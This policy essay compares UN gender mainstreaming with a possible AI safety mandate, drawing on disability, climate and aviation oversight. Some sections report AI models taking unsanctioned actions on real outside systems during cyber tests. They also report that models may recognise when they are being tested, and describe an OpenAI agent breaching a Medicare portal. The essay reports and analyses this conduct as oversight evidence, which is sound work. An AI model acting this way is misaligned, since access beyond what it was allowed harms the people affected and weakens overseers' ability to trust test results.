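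An agency would mostly depend on developers and specialist testers for evidence about dangers inside the most capable models. In 2026 there were three kinds of evidence about Anthropic, a leading AI company, and each had gaps.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 records of test runs but missed some. Staff found the missing records, which included a fourth incident from January, while gathering material for METR in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

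The first count was therefore too low, and preparations for an outside review helped correct it. A low total in an agency's own incident log may also mean only that nobody searched thoroughly. Still, incident reports are the only one of the three kinds of evidence that starts from what a system did in the world.

Tests can reveal a danger before it harms customers. The UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without some of the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The test therefore caused some of the harm that testing is supposed to prevent. Ordinary users should not expect the same rate, because the test used different settings.

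Testers can miss a problem if they do too few runs. If the institute had stopped after five, it would have had about a 30 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, testers would need about 3,000 runs. The difficulty of the tasks matters too. In June, METR (2026) gave the same model 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

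An independent reviewer can assess whether all this evidence supports the company's conclusion. In the risk report, Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as a best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

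A model can be low-risk because people control it well or because it is too weak to do much damage, and the second kind of safety disappears as models improve. Anyone measuring the outcome of a safety mandate therefore needs to record why a model is low-risk. Otherwise, they could credit the safeguards for safety that came from the model's weakness. Critics of counting make much the same point about causes.

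The METR researchers' review was also limited. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions. Even this modest access let them see examples missing from the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

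METR had much more access for two assessments it published on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Readers could see this disagreement but not all the grounds for METR's views. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

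Most UN agencies could not commission a review like this, but they could ask a supplier for one. They should then ask what the reviewers saw, who could block publication, and whether the conclusion would still hold for a more capable model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which shows that reviewers can examine several developers together. An agency choosing between suppliers would find a joint review more useful than separate reviews done on different terms.

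### Signs of box-ticking

An evaluator of a safety mandate could look for these signs, most of which have a counterpart in the gender evidence:

- Staff complete assessments just before approval and never open them again. The dates in the project files will usually show this.
- Every project passes, and nobody can name one that changed because of an assessment. The African Development Bank (2020) warned that projects with nominal actions and no discernible effect could still count as having mainstreamed gender.
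- Coverage approaches 100 per cent while the time and money for each assessment fall, as happened with project design at IFAD.
- Reports list courses, committees and documents, but give no result that would count as failure.
- The people running a system have never seen its risk assessment, or can't explain what they would do if the system failed.
- Different projects have nearly identical assessments, even though one system schedules meetings and another decides who gets food.
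- The agency learns about serious problems only from journalists, recipients or other outsiders.

Any of these signs can have an innocent explanation. An agency may approve every project because its staff drop the dangerous ones early, and two similar tools may deserve similar assessments. The evaluator could check by submitting a realistic project file with a serious fault in it. The agency's head would know about the test, but the staff who review projects would not. If the staff complete every box and approve the file without asking about the fault, the evaluator can ask to see the last ten real files they approved.

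## Making agencies comply and surviving political opposition

An evaluator can catch staff approving a faulty file, but only someone with power over the agency's budget, its reputation or its managers' careers can make it do better. Some of the clearest evidence on whether such power works comes from the European Commission, which ran two gender mandates in the same departments and enforced only one of them.

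### Persuasion and enforcement in the European Commission

*Mainstreaming Gender in the European Union* (Hafner-Burton and Pollack, 2008) distinguishes soft incentives from hard ones. Soft incentives are meant to win officials over through training, handbooks and networks of interested colleagues. Hard incentives give officials precise, binding duties with consequences attached. The paper counts public rankings of departments as hard, though milder than making promotion depend on results.

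The Commission relied on soft incentives for gender mainstreaming. A group of commissioners was supposed to meet four times a year to steer the work, but it met only once in 2007. Most of the staff who attended the working group below it were too junior to overcome resistance in their departments. One official told the researchers that gender was "not going to be the reason why your thing goes up or down".

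Hafner-Burton and Pollack counted the gender activities the Commission recorded for 2007. Of its 41 departments and services, 17 had none, while the employment department, which led the work on gender, had 40 of the 91 activities. Some of the 41 are internal services with little influence on policy, but even among the 23 departments responsible for policy or external relations, six had no activities and ten had only one or two.

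The second mandate dealt with hiring and promoting women within the Commission. Three programmes between 1988 and 2000 had relied on encouragement and, from 1995, non-binding targets. A fourth programme, which began in 2004, was much stricter:

1. The Commission set yearly targets for each department's appointments of women.
2. Each department had to write an action plan and make a senior official responsible for it.
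3. The administration department published how each department was doing. Its first report named the 20 that had no plan.
4. When the Commission missed its targets in early 2006, it added binding measures. Departments that fell short had to explain themselves in writing, selection panels had to include both sexes, and all managers had to take training.

In 2007 the Commission for the first time met its targets for appointing women to all three groups of posts. Women received 35.1 per cent of senior management appointments, 31.5 per cent of middle management appointments and 54.2 per cent of appointments below that level. An official said it was "horrible" for a commissioner's chief of staff to have to explain that their department was among the worst.

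Comparing two mandates in one organisation rules out many other explanations, and one might have expected hiring targets to meet more resistance because they threatened men's careers. But, as the researchers acknowledge, counting appointments is much easier than judging whether a transport policy takes women into account. The Commission also found that much of the improvement came from nationals of the ten countries that joined the EU in 2004. Women's share of administrators had already risen from 14 to 23.5 per cent in the decade before the fourth programme.

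The first results of the binding measures also come from a small number of cases. Between April and June 2007, 14 selection procedures led to the appointment of seven women. If each post had a 30 per cent chance of going to a woman, women would get at least seven of the 14 about 9 per cent of the time by luck.

Some practitioners think hard incentives do harm. Gender advocates at the World Bank avoided formal mandates because they feared "a sterile filling-in of boxes". The later growth in low-scoring projects suggests this fear was reasonable. For AI, drafters could attach penalties to things that an outsider can verify, such as whether a system has a current test. Training would still have to teach staff to ask good questions about the test results.

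### Six levers in the UN system

The UN's main levers on gender differ in who controls them and whether anyone loses anything by ignoring them.

| Lever | Who can use it | Possible penalty | Use for gender equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual letter to the agency's head | The head of UN Women | None | Sent every year |
| Governing board | The governments on the board | Instructions to the agency's head, or changes to the budget | Several boards have asked for better compliance |
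| Chief Executives Board | The heads of UN organisations | None | Endorsed the scorecard, but did not formally monitor its results in the first phase |
| Economic and Social Council | Its 54 member governments | Public criticism | Calls for accountability in yearly resolutions |
| Managers' appraisals | Agency heads and supervisors | A poor rating, which can harm a career | Used in several entities, often only for the balance of women and men on staff |
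| Donor conditions | Governments and funds that pay for the work | Loss of money | The Peacebuilding Fund rejects projects that do nothing for gender equality |

UN Women told inspectors Kamioka and Cronin, for their 2019 review, that it does not "police" other agencies. Its letter about an agency's ratings therefore matters most when someone with more authority reads it. ITU's Secretary-General passes the letter to the ITU Council, where governments can ask about poor ratings. The inspectors wanted every agency's governing board to receive the letter, along with the agency head's plans for improvement.

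Some governing bodies have been firmer than others. ITU's highest governing conference instructed the agency's head to submit the reports and improve compliance. The industrial development agency's conference "encouraged" its head to carry out the relevant requirements, and UNESCO's board took note of progress and encouraged more. None of these decisions included a penalty.

A board can do much more when its members care enough. In October 2026 the board of UNAIDS, the UN's HIV/AIDS programme, rejected Guterres's proposal to close the programme by the end of the year, according to *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation* (Cullinan, 2026).

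The Chief Executives Board is awkwardly placed to enforce compliance because its members run the agencies they would have to criticise. The Economic and Social Council could not press individual agencies while it received only results combined across agencies.

Performance appraisals could hold the managers who approve projects accountable, but the UN has often used them to measure whether managers hire women rather than whether their projects serve women. A manager could earn a good rating while funding an irrigation project that ignores women farmers. For AI, supervisors could use appraisals to check whether a manager had launched any system without the required test.

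Donors can help as well as punish. Switzerland contributed $600,000 toward running the scorecard from 2014 to 2017. When the money ran out, UN Women worried about how to support the next version. Donors can also withdraw money because they oppose the mandate itself.

### Governments that reject the gender mandate

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave UN Women and 65 other international bodies that his administration considered contrary to American interests. UN Women has no separate membership, so leaving it means ending participation and funding. The United States kept its seat on the Commission on the Status of Women, the UN's main forum on women's rights, and used it to oppose the Commission's conclusions two months later.

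The Commission adopted those conclusions, on women's access to justice, on 9 March 2026, according to UN Women's *Session outcomes* (2026). The vote was 37 to one, with six abstentions. IBTimes UK's *US Under Trump Stands Alone Against UN Women's Rights Resolution* lists the abstainers as Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Mali, Mauritania and Saudi Arabia. The vote broke the tradition of adopting such conclusions by consensus, which the article dates to 1996.

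JURIST's *US votes against adopting UN Women's report over abortion, gender concerns* reports that the United States objected to wording on abortion rights, "gender ideology" and the regulation of AI. Other members quickly rejected its amendments. The objection to AI regulation shows a risk of combining gender and AI safety in one text, since a government that opposes either subject may vote against both.

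In *Report Reveals Vast Divide on Gender Between UN Agencies, Member States*, C-Fam, an American group that opposes abortion, argues that governments at the 1995 Beijing conference agreed to use "gender" only in its ordinary, generally accepted sense. It says that governments have repeatedly refused to recognise an international right to abortion. It concludes that UN agencies that now write about "gender-diverse people" and "sexual and reproductive health and rights" are pursuing an agenda that governments never approved.

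Some governments object on grounds of sovereignty. In November 2026 UN members voted on a resolution about preventing violence against women, including online. An amendment would have made the whole text subject to national sovereignty. Cullinan (2026), in *Somalia Votes Against UN Resolution On Violence Against Women*, reports that the amendment failed. Somalia cast the only vote against the resolution, and six countries, including the United States and Russia, abstained.

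Nine civil society groups, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, had opposed the amendment. They warned that governments could add the same exception to any future resolution. They also cited the Vienna Declaration of 1993, which says that states must bear national differences in mind but must protect all human rights, whatever their political, economic and cultural systems.

The Vienna Declaration is a good answer to the claim that sovereignty overrides human rights, but it does not settle whether governments agreed to a particular right. C-Fam's complaint that agencies exceed their instructions is strongest where staff use terms that governments have rejected. It is much weaker against the March conclusions, which government delegates negotiated and adopted themselves.

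A safety mandate could attract the same complaint. If governments agreed to prevent loss of life and an agency later used the mandate to restrict political speech, opponents would have good reason to say the agency had gone too far. Drafters could require the agency to return to its governing board before it widened its definition of safety.

### The proposed merger of UN Women and UNFPA

Guterres has proposed merging UN Women with the UN Population Fund (UNFPA), which works on reproductive health, population data and gender-based violence. The proposal is part of UN80, his programme for cutting costs and streamlining the UN. Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed said that "the status quo is not an option" when she presented the first findings to governments (UN News (2026)).

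The UN's assessment team found that UN Women and UNFPA had distinct mandates and little overlap in their work. Health Policy Watch's *Controversy Over Merger Between UN Women and UNFPA Continues* reports that the team still called the merger technically sound, provided that the new agency kept both mandates and had political, legal and financial safeguards. The team expected eventual savings of $32–38 million a year. Before transition costs, that is less than 2 per cent of the roughly $2.2 billion the two agencies spent in 2024.

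More than 1,400 feminist organisations and individuals asked Guterres to withdraw the proposal. They argued that it would create "one larger, more exposed target". A separate report for the two agencies' boards found that the agencies could make significant savings by working more closely without merging.

The critics' argument is persuasive because UNFPA already attracts opposition over abortion, and a merger would expose the coordination of gender equality to the same attacks. UNFPA also spends more than twice as much as UN Women, so the new agency's managers could pay less attention to coordination. However, a larger agency might survive the loss of one donor more easily.

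The merger was still a proposal in September 2026, and neither board had made a recommendation on it. Both had said at their annual sessions that year that they had too little information to do so (UNFPA, 2026). Guterres told the General Assembly in early September that he would consider the next steps in light of the boards' findings. The papers for that month's UN Women board meeting included alternatives to a merger (UN Women, *Second Regular Session 2026*, 2026).

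### Did spreading the work protect it?

Spreading gender work across the UN has made it harder to abolish. The United States' withdrawal from UN Women did not cancel the duties of the other agencies on the scorecard. To abolish the whole mandate, governments and agency heads would have to undo decisions in several places, and the 2026 votes suggest that opponents are far from a majority.

But an agency can cut its own gender work without asking anyone to abolish the mandate. If each of 75 UN entities employed two gender specialists and cut one, the UN would lose half of these specialists, but no single cut would be large enough to make the news. The proposal to merge two agencies, by contrast, prompted a letter with more than 1,400 signatories.

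Gender work seems to be losing ground quietly, since many entities told UN Women that their arrangements for it had weakened or soon would. Government support can also fade quietly. Center on International Cooperation's *UNGA81* (2026) reports that 75 countries backed the yearly joint statement on gender and disarmament in 2026, down from 92 in 2025. Few speakers in a debate on poverty mentioned gender, although women's role in development was on the agenda.

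Financial pressure explains some of the cuts, and agencies might have lost the same posts if UN Women had employed all the specialists. Mainstreaming can also weaken dedicated work directly. Maria Stratigaki, a scholar cited by Hafner-Burton and Pollack, criticised it for drawing money and attention away from the EU's existing equality policies.

Spreading gender work across agencies seems to have protected the mandate better than it protected the staff. A safety mandate could reduce this problem by requiring each agency to publish its number of safety posts and tests every year, and to get its board's approval before cutting either by more than a fifth. The governments on the board would then at least know about large cuts.

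### Where governments stand on UN work on AI

Most governments support some UN role in AI, but the United States does not want the UN to govern it. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the members of the Scientific Panel, and the American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. In November 2026 Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

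Drafters should not count on American support for a safety mandate, because the United States has objected to AI wording in a text on women's access to justice. But the mandate would not regulate American companies directly, so an American official who wants the UN to waste less money might welcome a rule against buying untested software.

China presents itself as a supporter of the UN's work on AI and of poorer countries' access to the technology. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity-building without a vote. China has also set up the World AI Cooperation Organization outside the UN, so a UN safety mandate would not bind that organisation. If a UN agency refused to fund an untested AI system, a government might ask the new organisation for help instead. That risk is a good reason for the agency to offer testing when it refuses funding.

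The Group of 77, which has about 130 members, matters more than either power in a General Assembly vote. If all 193 UN members voted, an ordinary resolution would need 97 votes. It could easily pass without the United States, but if the whole Group opposed it, only about 60 votes would remain. The Group's members don't always vote together, but many put capacity-building first, so a mandate that offered their governments testing laboratories and trained staff would have a much better chance of passing than one that only added conditions to projects.

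Governments have recently been willing to act over American objections. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026) reports that the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemic preparedness by 153 votes to three, with the United States, Argentina and Israel voting against. But political declarations do not oblige anyone to fund the commitments in them.

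### What a safety mandate could do without the United States

| Step | Possible without US support? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A General Assembly resolution calling for the mandate | Yes, if enough of the Group of 77 agree | The Assembly cannot order ITU or UNESCO to comply |
| A joint instruction from the Chief Executives Board | Probably | Agency heads may fear losing American money |
| Binding rules from an agency's governing board | At some agencies | The United States still has influence on many boards |
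| An agency head's rules on buying AI and appraising managers | Yes | The next head can reverse them |
| Conditions set by other donors | Yes | Aid budgets are shrinking |
| Secure funding from the UN's regular budget | Unlikely | The UN relies on the United States for 22 per cent of this budget |
| Tests of unreleased American models | Only if the companies agree | No UN body can compel them |

UNESCO's board could adopt binding rules without the United States after it leaves at the end of December. The United States remains a member of ITU, where governments usually try to reach consensus. Votes at the World Bank depend on shareholding, and the United States has the largest share. Waiting for every board to agree could therefore delay the rules for a very long time.

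An agency head could start sooner with a purchasing rule. For a food-aid tool, the contract could require the supplier to provide its test results, allow outside testing and report any major change to the model. The agency would not need any government's permission to refuse to buy from a company that rejected these terms. Refusing would have little effect on a company that earns almost nothing from the UN, but it would keep the untested tool away from the people receiving food.

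Agencies could pool their purchases to gain more influence. They could also use models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), because outside experts can test these models directly. But neither step would let the UN inspect the most advanced unreleased models in American laboratories without the companies' agreement or a change of policy in Washington.

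## Testing the comparison against disability, climate and aviation safety

Governments have argued over the meaning of "gender" since the Beijing conference, so some of the gender mandate's troubles may come from its subject. A mandate on something less divisive might avoid them. International bodies also monitor work on disability, climate change and aviation safety. Drafters of an AI safety mandate should expect any problem that recurs in all these fields.

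### A second scorecard, for disability

In 2019 the UN Chief Executives Board endorsed the *United Nations Disability Inclusion Strategy* for including people with disabilities in all of the UN's work. The strategy was modelled on UN-SWAP, the UN's gender scorecard (UN Chief Executives Board, 2019). Entities rate themselves every year on 15 indicators, plus one on conferences, using the same levels as UN-SWAP.

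Entities met or exceeded 16 per cent of the disability requirements in 2019 and 42 per cent in 2024. The gender scorecard started higher and rose further in its first five years, from 31 to 65 per cent. The number of entities reporting on disability grew from 57 to 85, so the figures for 2019 and 2024 cover different groups.

*Evaluation of the United Nations Disability Inclusion Strategy* (2025), an independent study by the UNSDG System-Wide Evaluation Office, covered 37 entities and 15 country teams, and surveyed UN staff with disabilities and members of disability organisations. It found that 19 of the 104 eligible entities did not report in 2024. Some staff thought reporting was optional because the strategy did not come from a resolution by governments. All 132 UN country teams reported, because the officials who coordinate them are required to report. The Chief Executives Board could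 probably issue a safety instruction faster than governments could negotiate one, but some agencies might treat it as optional too.

The table shows some disability results from a United Nations progress report next to the closest gender results from UN Women. The indicators differ, so only the broad pattern is comparable.

| Subject | Disability: met or exceeded, 2019 | Disability: met or exceeded, 2024 | Nearest gender result, 2024 |
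|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 23% | 66% | 76% had a gender unit |
| Communication | 12% | 60% | 95% regularly shared information on gender equality |
| Policy | 10% | 54% | 87% had an up-to-date policy |
| Leadership | 16% | 52% | 95% had senior managers who championed the subject |
| Staffing | 17% | 17% | 43% had equal numbers of women and men at all professional levels |
| Tracking money | No indicator | No indicator | 63% had a tracking system |

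On both subjects, entities did better at writing policies and communicating than at changing who works for them. Nearly all entities now have a policy for recruiting and keeping staff with disabilities, but only 2 per cent reported an increase in such staff. The true figure may be higher, because many people do not tell their employer about a disability.

The disability scorecard can't show whether funding lagged in the same way, because its first version had no separate indicator for funding. Entities had to track their disability spending only if they wanted to exceed the requirements on strategic planning. The evaluators found that hardly any entities tracked it and that most were short of resources. Staff usually handled disability on top of their existing duties, as many gender focal points do with gender work.

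Purchasing is the most relevant indicator for an AI mandate. Both UN reports give 4 per cent as the share of entities that met or exceeded the purchasing requirements in 2019. For 2024, the progress report gives 38 per cent and the evaluation 22.5 per cent, possibly because the evaluation used early data. Even on the higher figure, most entities were not meeting the requirements five years after the strategy began.

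Entities also answered "not applicable" more often. On country programmes, the number doing so rose from 34 to 63, faster than the number of entities reporting, and the evaluators could not explain why. The scorecard had no penalty for poor results, and the UN published only combined figures, so outsiders could not question a particular agency.

Some agencies improved a great deal anyway. The World Food Programme missed every requirement in 2019. In 2020 its board approved a plan to fix this, and the board has received yearly progress reports since 2021. By 2024 the agency met or exceeded requirements on all but three indicators. Larger entities generally scored better, so the agency's size probably helped, along with its board. Disability Debrief's *The United Nations isn't doing enough on disability* describes the strategy as an attempt to make such work "less dependent on the hustle factor",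 but in other entities progress still depended on individual champions.

The UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations Disability Inclusion Strategy 2.0 (2026-2030)* (2026) adds indicators on digital accessibility, data and resource tracking. To meet the requirements on resources, an entity needs a tracking system and yearly training in how to use it, but does not have to spend any particular amount. Entities will still rate themselves.

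The gender and disability mandates both changed policies faster than staffing. Opposition to gender equality can't fully explain this, because most governments have ratified the UN convention on disability rights. But the disability strategy is not an independent test, because its drafters copied the gender scorecard and may have copied its weaknesses. Climate and aviation bodies check compliance differently.

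### Expert review under the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments set their own climate targets and report on them every two years. Outside experts then review each report. Icmeli writes in *Transparency Outlook* that they check, among other things, whether the information is consistent, how far the government has progressed towards its target, and where it needs help. Finally, other governments can ask questions online and at a public session.

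This is a stronger check than self-rating, but the experts are not allowed to judge whether a government's target is ambitious enough. Governments face no penalty under the agreement for missing their targets, and they can leave it, as the United States did in January 2026. C2ES (2025), a climate think tank, describes the system as a way of "building mutual confidence".

Reviews take a lot of people. In *Transparency Outlook*, a separate presentation from Icmeli's, Jigme (2026) counted 129 first reports by February 2026, 87 of them from developing countries. By the end of 2025, a year after the first reports were due, more than 300 experts had completed 50 reviews, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* (2026). The UN climate secretariat planned another 32 reviews for the first quarter of 2026, which would have left 47 reports unreviewed.

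Second reports are due on 31 December 2026, according to the UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*. A government whose first review comes late that year will have little time to use the comments. If safety reviewers worked at this pace, some agencies would replace an AI system before anyone had reviewed it.

Climate aid has the same coding problem as gender aid. The OECD's climate markers use the same scale as its gender marker, and donors code their own projects under both. In *Climate Adaptation Finance: Fact or Fiction?* (2021), the aid organisation CARE reassessed 112 projects that donors had counted as helping countries adapt to climate change. It concluded that donors had overstated the adaptation spending by 42 per cent. The projects came from a few countries, so this is not a global error rate.

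Axel and Katharina Michaelowa had already recoded a decade of aid projects for *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?* (2011). They found that political incentives affected how donors coded their projects, so better training alone would not have fixed the figures. Donors who code their own projects therefore seem likely to exaggerate on any subject voters care about.

### How ICAO audits governments

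The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards for international flights. Since 1999 its auditors have checked how well governments supervise the airlines, airports and air traffic services in their countries. ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)* describes the audits' purpose as assessing "a State's capability in providing safety oversight". The auditors therefore examine the regulator and leave it to inspect individual airlines.

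1. Auditors use standard questions on eight subjects, including legislation, pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation.
2. They visit the country periodically. Between audits, ICAO analyses safety data and sends teams to confirm that governments have fixed earlier problems.
3. A government's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which the auditors find its arrangements satisfactory, as the law firm Deneys explains. If 800 questions apply and 560 answers are satisfactory, the score is 70 per cent.
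4. ICAO publishes each government's score by subject, beside the global average, in a public viewer called ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*.
5. Auditors raise a "significant safety concern" if a government lets an operator keep working below minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk to international flights.

After raising a serious concern, ICAO asks the government to correct the problem urgently. If the government doesn't, ICAO warns other governments and then the public. ICAO can't ground an airline, but other governments can restrict its flights. In 2015, after auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision of its airlines, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO published its concern that June and lifted it in 2017, after Thailand had begun recertifying its airlines. Thai officials had a strong reason to act because their airlines were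 losing business.

Governments' average score for supervising aviation safety reached 69 per cent in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*. For 2022–2024, ICAO reported an average of 68.67 per cent, with only 56.05 per cent for accident investigation. These scores do not measure the share of flights that are safe.

Individual governments can improve quickly. LogistAfrica's *Nigeria* reports that the country's score rose from 70.12 per cent in 2023 to 91.45 per cent in April 2026, after officials studied what caused the problems and followed a correction plan. Part of that rise was to be expected, because ICAO's team came to check the corrections. Still, outsiders confirmed them, which UN-SWAP did not require when an entity improved its rating.

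ICAO says that governments worldwide have the most trouble fixing known problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out continuous inspections. Aviation regulators still struggle with staffing and follow-up after more than 25 years of outside audits, and evaluators found gender and disability work weak in the same areas. An outside audit can expose a shortage of inspectors, but the government still has to pay to hire them.

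| | Gender and disability scorecards | Paris Agreement | ICAO audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The agency itself; a central team checks its report | Outside experts | ICAO's auditors |
| Standard | Common indicators | Reporting rules and the government's own target | Questions based on common safety standards |
| What outsiders can see | Each agency's results for gender; combined results for disability | Government reports and expert reviews | Scores by subject, and serious concerns that remain unresolved |
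| What follows a bad result | A plan to improve | Advice and questions | A correction plan; other governments may restrict flights |

The aviation system is the best of these models for AI safety, but it depends on conditions that AI lacks. Governments agreed in 1944 to set common aviation standards, and took another 55 years to start regular audits. They also control who may land at their airports. A government can't always tell when a foreign AI system has entered its networks, so it may not be able to refuse entry in the same way.

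### How AI safety differs from gender equality

Better indicators can't remove the largest difference between gender mainstreaming and AI safety, which is how much a UN agency can do alone. An agency can carry out much of the gender mandate without anyone else's cooperation. It can promote more women, redesign an irrigation project or stop funding one that excludes women. But the most dangerous AI systems come from companies outside the UN, and an agency that managed its own AI perfectly would not make those companies' laboratories safer.

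AI also changes faster than UN procedures. The UN replaced its first disability strategy after seven years. When ICAO's team returned to Nigeria less than three years after the previous audit, the findings from that audit were still useful to officials. At METR's estimated rate, the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete would grow about a thousandfold over three years. Nobody knows whether that rate will last, but even a much slower one could make a three-year-old safety test worthless.

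Expertise is scarce in every field described here, but the shortage is worse for AI. Climate experts have published methods for counting emissions, and aviation auditors have decades of accident investigations. People who assess advanced AI often lack both settled methods and full access to the evidence, as METR's reviews of Anthropic showed.

Finally, in AI safety, good results at most agencies may not make up for a failure at one. A gender mandate has still achieved a great deal if 70 agencies serve women better and five do not, but few people would call an AI safety mandate a success if 70 agencies controlled their AI systems and one of the other five let a system cause mass deaths. Aviation is similar to AI in this respect, and ICAO publishes serious safety concerns separately from its scores so that a government can't use a good average to hide one.

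### The chance that every safeguard works

Suppose that each of 75 international bodies independently has a 95 per cent chance of having adequate safeguards. The chance that all 75 have them is about 2 per cent (0.95 to the power of 75). On average, between three and four bodies would lack them, yet a scorecard would show about 95 per cent compliance and look excellent. For a 90 per cent chance that all 75 had adequate safeguards, each body would need a chance of about 99.86 per cent.

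The bodies would not really be independent, because many buy from the same suppliers or follow the same guidance, and many might rely on the same review team. If three suppliers each served 25 of the bodies, and each supplier had a 95 per cent chance of providing adequate safeguards, the chance that all 75 were covered would rise to about 86 per cent. But one supplier's mistake would leave 25 bodies exposed at once. The average number of exposed bodies would stay the same, but failures would be rarer and much larger.

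A shared review team could likewise raise every agency's standard, but if its test missed a fault, every agency that relied on the test would miss it too. For the most dangerous systems, a second team using a different method would be worth the cost.

The calculation also exaggerates the danger in the UN itself. Most UN bodies use AI for things like translation, research or training, where a failure could embarrass the agency or harm a few people but not cause a catastrophe. If only four of the 75 ran systems that could kill many people, the chance that all four had adequate safeguards would be about 81 per cent. Even a system with inadequate safeguards would have to fail before it caused a disaster.

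Reviewers would do more good by repeatedly testing the few systems that could cause severe harm, so a safety mandate should not require perfection from all 75 bodies. To find those systems, reviewers would still need some information from all 75, because a body may not realise that its system is dangerous.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent from OpenAI entered a restricted website for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI told Services Australia, the government agency responsible, 12 weeks later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

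*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent had reached both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said nobody believed at that stage that it had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

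Albanese made the breach public in a speech at the UN in late September. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may have been affected, and that Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that revealed delays in Canberra too.

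A safety mandate on UN agencies would not have covered any of this. The agent, a private company's research model, entered a national government's website. No UN body had to buy, fund or recommend anything for that to happen, so nothing would have triggered a UN review. The breach could have happened even if every UN agency had a complete inventory and a perfect safety score on 18 June.

An Australian safety plan of the kind described earlier would have only partly helped. An office for incident reports can warn other departments once it learns of a breach, but it can't act on one the company hasn't yet disclosed. Australia would also have needed a law requiring developers to search for such incidents and report them quickly.

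The direct harm seems to have been small, and one breach can't show how often such breaches happen. But it shows that a government can be exposed to an AI system it never chose to use. Gender mainstreaming had no close equivalent, because agencies and governments could at least find out which projects they were running.

### What UN bodies could still influence

Defenders of a UN mandate can reply that UN bodies influence far more AI than they use. In aviation, ICAO does not run airlines, but governments write its standards into national law, its auditors check the regulators, and other governments can act on what the auditors find. ITU could similarly write standards on how developers keep records of their agents' actions, and governments could make those standards compulsory. These records would help a company find a breach and tell the owner of the breached system what the agent had done.

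UN agencies could also use their contracts to require every AI supplier to tell affected governments within 72 hours of discovering that one of its models had entered a system without permission. The clause would need to cover all the supplier's models, including unreleased ones. As with other purchasing rules, suppliers would be more likely to agree if agencies asked together.

UN advisers can probably help most by working with ministries to write rules. Many governments lack the resources to develop an AI incident law alone. UN advisers could give them a model text, explain how to enforce it and help them compare reports from different countries. A company that sells AI products in dozens of countries would find it hard to ignore a duty that all those countries had adopted.

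The reply is a good argument for including standards, purchasing and policy advice in a safety mandate, but it is less convincing that the mandate would prevent the worst failures soon. Most UN entities had not met the disability strategy's purchasing requirements after five years, although those requirements were much simpler than testing an AI agent. ITU's standards are voluntary, and the governments with the most power over leading developers might never make them compulsory.

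The wording of any national law would matter too. Suppose a country had copied a rule requiring companies to report a breach within 72 hours. If the 72 hours began only when the company noticed the breach, a company that rarely checked its records could still take 12 weeks to report it. If the rule covered only products on sale, it would not have applied to the research model that entered the Medicare portal.
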